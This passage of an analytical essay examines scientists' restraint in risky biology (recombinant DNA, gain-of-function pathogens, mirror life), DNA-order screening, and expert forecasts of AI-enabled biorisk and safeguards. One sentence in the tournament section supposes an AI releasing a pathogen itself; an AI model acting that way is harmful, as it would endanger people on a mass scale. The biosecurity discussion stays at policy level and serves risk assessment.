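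Maas accepts that cost, doubts about feasibility or political infighting explain some of his cases, but he thinks that in a few, the people involved really were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he argues that historians of technology should admit evidence from all kinds of societies, including premodern ones, instead of ruling out awkward cases in advance. That approach is reasonable for studying how many paths technology could have taken, but it helps less in judging whether a modern laboratory will give up a discovery it wants and can make.

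AI Impacts deals with the objection better, because it counts a case only if somebody gave up something valuable, and it keeps a separate list for technologies that people neglected for other reasons. Its list of restraint cases is much shorter as a result. Neither collection can be used to calculate a success rate for restraint, because both were compiled by searching for cases where people held back, and neither includes cases where people tried to and failed.

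Grace concludes, more modestly, that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If penicillin could be delayed for eleven years through neglect, a deliberate delay of the same length is possible. Cases in which scientists tried to delay a technology are better evidence of whether they can.

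### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including several inventors of the new methods, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The request had no legal force and there was no penalty for ignoring it, but no laboratory is known to have ignored it. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, their leaders mostly knew one another, and they were asked only for a temporary pause of some months.

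About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975, seven months into a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. The precautions included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

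The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. It began to loosen them within three years, as experience and new experiments suggested that the dangers were much smaller than feared. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special approval. Engineered bacteria produced human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it for sale in 1982, so the delay probably did little harm to medicine.

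The guidelines still exist half a century later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural disease agents and toxins, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. NIH's comparison of the two (2026) shows that the new policy, like the guidelines, would apply only as a condition of NIH funding.

### Restraint or managed continuation?

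Grace counts the moratorium and the rules that followed as restraint. Critics say scientists arranged to continue their research on their own terms. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright later argued that competition and commercial interest, as well as new evidence, drove the loosening of the rules. Congress was also considering laws that might have been stricter, which gave scientists a reason to regulate themselves, but none of the bills passed.

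Both descriptions are accurate. Scientists did stop, and some experiments stayed off limits for years. But almost nobody at Asilomar wanted to give up genetic engineering, so the episode is weak evidence about whether scientists would give up a field they valued. It is much better evidence that they can delay work long enough to study a danger. No serious harm from recombinant DNA followed, but that doesn't show whether the precautions worked or were never needed.

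Asilomar is also a weaker precedent for preventing misuse than its fame suggests, because the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly starting to apply the same techniques to weapons. Containment rules help careful laboratories prevent accidental releases, but they don't stop someone from releasing an organism deliberately.

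### Pathogens that scientists make more dangerous

The next pause came after scientists had already done the experiments in question. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such gain-of-function research say it helps predict which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, while opponents think it risks causing one.

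An American advisory board asked the two teams to leave important details out of their papers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year. But the board changed its mind in March, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export license before submitting his paper, then granted it. The pause delayed further experiments but did not stop the results of the first ones from spreading.

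The second pause came from the government. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The order halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review of proposals. By early 2019 they had approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

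A third pause is still in force. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, which took them more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, goes further than the earlier pauses because it is meant to be permanent. It bars federal money for research that seeks or seriously risks any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. It can apply to any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

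Researchers must decide whether their own projects might fall under the ban and certify the answer in writing. A new independent board will review the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that report no problem. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. This is a serious threat to universities, but it doesn't affect people who never apply for federal grants.

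Scientists disagree about the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear its wording is too vague to clarify what the government will fund. The policy flatly prohibits seven kinds of work, but a footnote says the possible benefits for medicine "should be weighed" against the harm, which leaves a researcher unsure whether a project with large benefits is forbidden. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It also quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who expects a chilling effect on all research into infectious diseases.

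The projects already on hold lend some support to Gronvall's worry. About half of the 40 that agencies suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and others are studies of antibodies. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the new policy would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. If that is right, this kind of restraint weakens the defenses it is supposed to give scientists time to develop.

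The suspension remains until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system is running. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

The policy has two gaps that matter for misuse. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, so the U.S. Government acknowledges that only a new statute could stop such research nationwide. It also doesn't cover purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. A group of officials will monitor what AI makes possible in computational work. The policy therefore controls experiments much more tightly than designs, which makes sense as long as turning a design into an organism remains hard.

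### Mirror life

Scientists have had much more warning about mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from one form, and natural DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for each. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

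In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little resistance to a mirror bacterium. Predators that eat ordinary bacteria might also be unable to digest it. In the worst case, it would spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species at once. The researchers proposed that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders should not support the attempt. They wanted work to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

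For an outsider, the list of signatories is the most persuasive part of the case. It included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome scientists Craig Venter and George Church, and specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease. Some worked in China, India, Japan, Brazil and Germany. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project. People who condemn their own research program lose something by doing so, so their warning is more credible than the same one from a rival field.

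Another signatory, the synthetic biologist John Glass, has since said that nearly everyone considers mirror life a "very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than this agreement might suggest. The same tools that make useful mirror molecules could eventually help build a whole organism, so scientists have to decide where to stop. This is a smaller-scale case of von Neumann's objection to bans. Some researchers also doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to spread in nature, and nobody can safely make one to check.

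Scientists discussed the line at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, then at conferences in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. None of these meetings could bind anyone. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations that would permit beneficial mirror biology. The closest thing to a binding rule is the American policy of July 2026, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, among other work. 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against creating them, and that scientists were divided over a ban.

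Mirror life resembles the black ball in Bostrom's urn more closely than any other real proposal, and scientists recognized the danger before anyone could create it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention is the only reliable defense, because once one organism existed, the knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. An extreme individual could not make the first one, since that would take major scientific advances, but well-meaning scientists might make it and unintentionally put it within such a person's reach.

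The warning about mirror life carries a risk, because people with terrible aims can learn from it what to look for. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons grew partly out of warnings about them. But scientists could hardly have stopped a growing field without explaining why, and mirror life is at least a decade away, so an attacker can do little with the warning today.

### What made the pauses easier or harder

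The table compares the three cases.

| | Recombinant DNA | More dangerous pathogens | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after the first experiments | After the disputed experiments | Perhaps 10 to 30 years before anyone can do it |
| Laboratories able to do the work | Few at first, hundreds within years | Dozens | None yet |
| Benefit given up | Months of progress in a very valuable field | Disputed, possibly better preparation for pandemics | Apparently small, since work on mirror molecules can continue |
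| Enforcement | Peer pressure, then conditions on funding | Peer pressure, then limits on funding | Peer pressure, and a limit on American federal funding |
| Duration | Seven months, then rules that soon loosened | One year, then three years, then since May 2025 | Since December 2024, with no planned end |

Scientists agreed to restraint most readily when they were giving up little, either because the pause was short or because the forbidden part of the field had few uses. They found it hardest to agree about pathogens, where some believed that the dangerous experiments were also protective. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of how much scientists gave up from the effect of timing. The most encouraging case, mirror life, has barely begun, and nobody has yet had to forgo making a mirror organism that was within reach.

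Restraint is probably also easier before a technology works, because few people have built careers or companies around it yet. The leading AI laboratories, which had products to sell and rivals to beat, ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause, even though it was shorter than the pause biologists accepted in 1974.

### The least cautious laboratory decides

Agreement among nearly all scientists may not be enough for restraint to hold. When many laboratories can each do something alone, it happens as soon as one of them goes ahead, even if all the others think it a mistake. Bostrom, the philosopher Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper and showed that it can arise even if everybody means well.

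Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If *n* laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^*n*. This chance is 23 percent for five laboratories, 64 percent for 20 and more than 99 percent for 100. To keep the overall chance to 5 percent among 20 laboratories, each would need an error rate of 0.26 percent, or about one in 390.

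In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists not to publish results suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and its paper helped draw the German authorities' attention to the subject. The following year, American physicists set up a system for withholding sensitive papers. It worked better because journals took part, so a single unwilling author could no longer defeat the effort by publishing.

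In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Most of his profession thought it far too early to try this on people. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, and few scientists are known to have repeated the experiment. His punishment may have deterred others, but punishing someone after the fact would not help against an organism that spread by itself.

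Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that a laboratory treat the reluctance of others as evidence that it has misjudged the risk. In the example with 20 laboratories, a majority vote would be wrong less than once in a billion times. Real scientists read the same papers and share the same blind spots, so a vote would be far less reliable. This overlap also makes the curse weaker than the formula implies, because 20 laboratories that think alike behave more like a few.

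Limits on funding also help by reducing *n*. If they removed 15 of the 20 laboratories, the chance that anybody went ahead would fall from 64 to 23 percent, provided the remaining five were as careful as the other 15. They might not be, since those who seek private or foreign money may be the ones who disagree with the ban.

Creating mirror life is currently too large a task for one team to finish alone, which gives some protection against a single reckless laboratory. Each published step toward a mirror cell weakens that protection, so stopping well short of the organism would be safer than relying on everyone to refuse the last step. This analysis assumes that anyone who goes ahead has honestly misjudged the harm. Colleagues' opinions would not deter someone who wants to cause harm, and the risk from such a person depends on whether the means exist and who can get them.

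### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Restrictions on access are meant to keep dangerous people from getting the means to do harm, without limiting research. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies, so access could be controlled at the point of sale. A company can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Unlike a research ban, such screening doesn't require scientists to agree on which experiments are too risky. It can also expose a plot early enough for the police to act.

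Several large DNA suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, and the US government issued its first guidance a year later. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. The research policy of July 2026 does not regulate DNA orders either.

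American rules have worked by attaching conditions to buyers' grants, so they don't cover anyone who pays privately. Britain's guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary. A bipartisan bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would impose a legal duty on sellers, as would the Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025.

Voluntary screening is vulnerable to the unilateralist's problem, this time among companies instead of laboratories. If each of 38 suppliers had a 5 percent chance of being careless, a patient buyer would have an 86 percent chance of being able to find at least one that was. The real situation may be worse, because when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers in 2023, with the FBI's approval, 36 shipped orders that good screening should have stopped. Careless companies now have an advantage,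 since screening costs money and honest customers dislike delays. A legal duty to screen, with regular tests of this kind, would remove that advantage.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs failed to recognize many of them. The team told the suppliers before publishing and helped improve the programs, which then caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers also limited what they published, withholding some details and letting a third party decide who may see them.

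Screening DNA orders would not have stopped the anthrax letters if the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins sent them, because he already had the bacteria in his laboratory. Benchtop machines that print DNA could let buyers avoid the companies that screen orders, unless manufacturers build the same checks into the machines. But a person with no institution and no stock of pathogens has to get the material from somewhere, and a law requiring every seller to screen would leave fewer places to get it.

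## Forecasts and surveys of experts

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, began writing about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

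Rees expected that by 2020, thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe. In a passage quoted by the science writer Matt Ridley, he worried about "individual weirdos" who thought like the designers of computer viruses. In *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021), which Rees and Pinker wrote together, Pinker argued that people see pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which makes disaster seem more likely than it is. He also thought that any extreme and specific kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely. Rees replied that one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, so a long record of improvement can make people too confident.

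Covid-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

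In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus for settling their bet. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) closed with the answer no, so Pinker won. But Ridley, who believes the virus leaked, had pointed out that most of these agencies had taken no position. Pinker himself told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) accepted that his victory did not settle the scientific question.

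The origin of Covid-19 is still unsettled. Parenti (2026), in *The great Covid reckoning*, an opinion piece from August, cites the CIA's conclusion that the virus probably leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The CIA announced this conclusion, with low confidence, a few weeks after the bet's deadline, and the agency would not have counted as a public health agency anyway. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group report that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

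The dispute matters less for the question of misuse than it did for the bet, because a leak would have been an accident. No attack on the scale Rees feared took place, but he may still have been right about how many people would be able to carry one out and wrong about how many would do so. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of such an attack were 1 percent each year, there would still be an 83 percent chance of none from 2003 through 2020.

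### How AI changed the experts' estimates

Researchers can ask experts to estimate the probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might help people use biological weapons. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59 percent knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78 percent had doctorates. The institute calls it the largest study of expert views on the subject.

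Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The institute then asked how each of 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026 would change the estimate. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent. The generalists' answers were similar.

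These are conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The answer can reflect a link between two events even if one doesn't cause the other. If AI could match virologists by early 2026, it would probably also be better at planning, programming and other tasks, and respondents may have included the danger from those abilities too. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of what this one skill adds.

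The baseline also depended on a forecast about AI. Most respondents expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the virologists, so their 0.3 percent estimate mostly reflected the risk without such AI. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who had not changed their view of the risk given such AI should then have raised the estimate for 2028 to about 1.5 percent.

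### Would safeguards bring the risk back down?

The study also gives the most direct estimate of whether restricting access works. The institute asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. On that assumption alone, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25 percent. The institute then asked them to assume that two safeguards were also in place.

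- Developers have to keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

With both safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. They removed almost 90 percent of the estimated risk that the imagined AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). In a milder scenario, in which a tenth of non-experts could make the virus, they also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline.

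Even when told to assume that the ability to cause harm would be widespread, these experts did not think disaster was unavoidable, which is encouraging for people who favor controls at choke points. But they were judging safeguards that work as described. In practice, open-weight models with strong hacking skills are now only months behind closed ones, and the United States still has no law requiring DNA companies to screen orders. Respondents might also have assumed that governments able to pass such laws in time would be more competent in other ways, and credited the safeguards with the benefits of that competence.

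Comparison with the baseline makes the safeguards look slightly more effective than they are. Screening DNA orders would also hinder attackers who do not use AI, so the risk in a world with screening and no advanced AI should be below the 0.3 percent baseline. Even with the safeguards, the imagined AI would therefore add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

One pair of answers suggests that the exact figures are unreliable. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if half of non-experts could make influenza and at 1.5 percent if AI did well on a written test, although the first scenario sounds far more dangerous. The sample was small and the difference may mean nothing, but these answers do not seem to come from a precise model of the danger.

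### The 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. This survey defined a disaster more broadly, adding outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage, and it covered accidents as well as attacks. Before the panel knew the trial's results, its median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 percent.

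This is surprising, because o3 had matched the virologists months earlier. If the first panel's conditional answers were a good guide, and the second panel knew about the test, its estimate should have been much nearer 1.5 percent. The panels had different members, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, an imagined breakthrough may alarm people more than a real one they have lived with for a while without disaster. They may be right to relax if the test measured less than it seemed to, or they may have become used to the danger.

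Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 answered again three months later, after learning that AI had not clearly helped the novices. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave lower estimates than the rest both times, with a median of 0.18 percent before learning the results and 0.10 percent after.

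The institute also asked these people how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. If 25 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. This makes sense if making a virus is only one of several obstacles an attacker faces, and if part of the risk comes from accidents in professional laboratories.

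They did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 trial. The small increase implies very slow progress, although AI has so far advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's best-known work on these questions is its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could earn money by persuading others. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster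 put these chances at 9 and 1 percent.

The two groups disagreed even more about engineered pathogens, as Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports.

| Forecast | Biology experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 | 3.4 | 2 |
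| Expected number of bioweapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050 | 0 | 0.19 |

The last row is odd because the experts were more worried than the superforecasters about an engineered pathogen that kills hundreds of millions, yet their median forecast for attacks that kill 100,000 was zero. Williams suggests that one or both groups did not connect their estimates of total risk with their estimates of particular routes to it. The experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself, or have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

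Only seven biology experts completed the final survey on catastrophe and extinction, too few to represent their field. The tournament had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. About 42 percent of all its experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks unusually seriously. Clancy's model has the same problems because it used forecasts from this tournament.

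The groups' views hardly converged after months of debate, and few people changed their minds, even with money on offer. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. These dangers share some causes, but a general outlook probably explains part of the pattern. If so, averaging more people with the same outlook makes an estimate look firmer without making it more accurate.

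### How well have the forecasters done?

The obvious reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower numbers is their record, which they earned on questions about the next year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

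Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

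The record for 2025 alone looks better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast was almost exactly right on one difficult mathematics test and fairly close on several other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, which tests hacking and has the clearest connection to misuse. Forecasts for it were 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests, but they overestimated how much of that ability novices could use in a laboratory. Virologists did worst, expecting 40 percent of the AI group to succeed when only 5 percent did. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far, which also suggests that effects outside tests come later. The two errors do not simply cancel out, because the laboratory result may be a poor guide to 2028 if AI keeps improving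 faster than expected or starts to control laboratory equipment itself.

Nobody has a record of predicting the disaster itself, because it has not happened, unless Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Very small probabilities are also hard to think about. One reader discussing the tournament's results pointed to a survey in which members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "one in a million", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would exceed the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

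Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the 2026 update, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005 percent or less, while another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. It will take a long time to learn from experience which estimates are closer, because such epidemics would be rare even at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

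### What the estimates imply over decades

The surveys on AI and biology asked only about 2028. If the yearly risk stayed the same afterward, the chance of at least one human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would grow as follows. The last row uses the update's slightly broader definition.

| Median estimate | Yearly risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 experts, baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
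| 2025 experts, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 78% |
| 2025 experts, if half of non-experts can make influenza | 1.25% | 12% | 47% | 72% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 2026 update, after the trial | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |

If the risk were 1.5 percent a year, people now in their twenties would more likely than not live to see such an epidemic, but at 0.4 percent most of them probably would not. The safeguards would raise the median wait from about 46 years to 173, which leaves much more time to improve vaccines and other defenses, though they would not eliminate the risk.

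An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe, at least 800 million deaths at today's population, is closer. The experts gave a 3 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause such a catastrophe between 2022 and 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.8 percent. Spread evenly over those years, the chances are about 0.04 percent and 0.01 percent a year. At those rates, the chance would reach one half after about 1,800 years by the experts' estimate and 6,700 by the superforecasters'. The risk is unlikely to stay constant, however, since better AI could raise it and better defenses could lower it.
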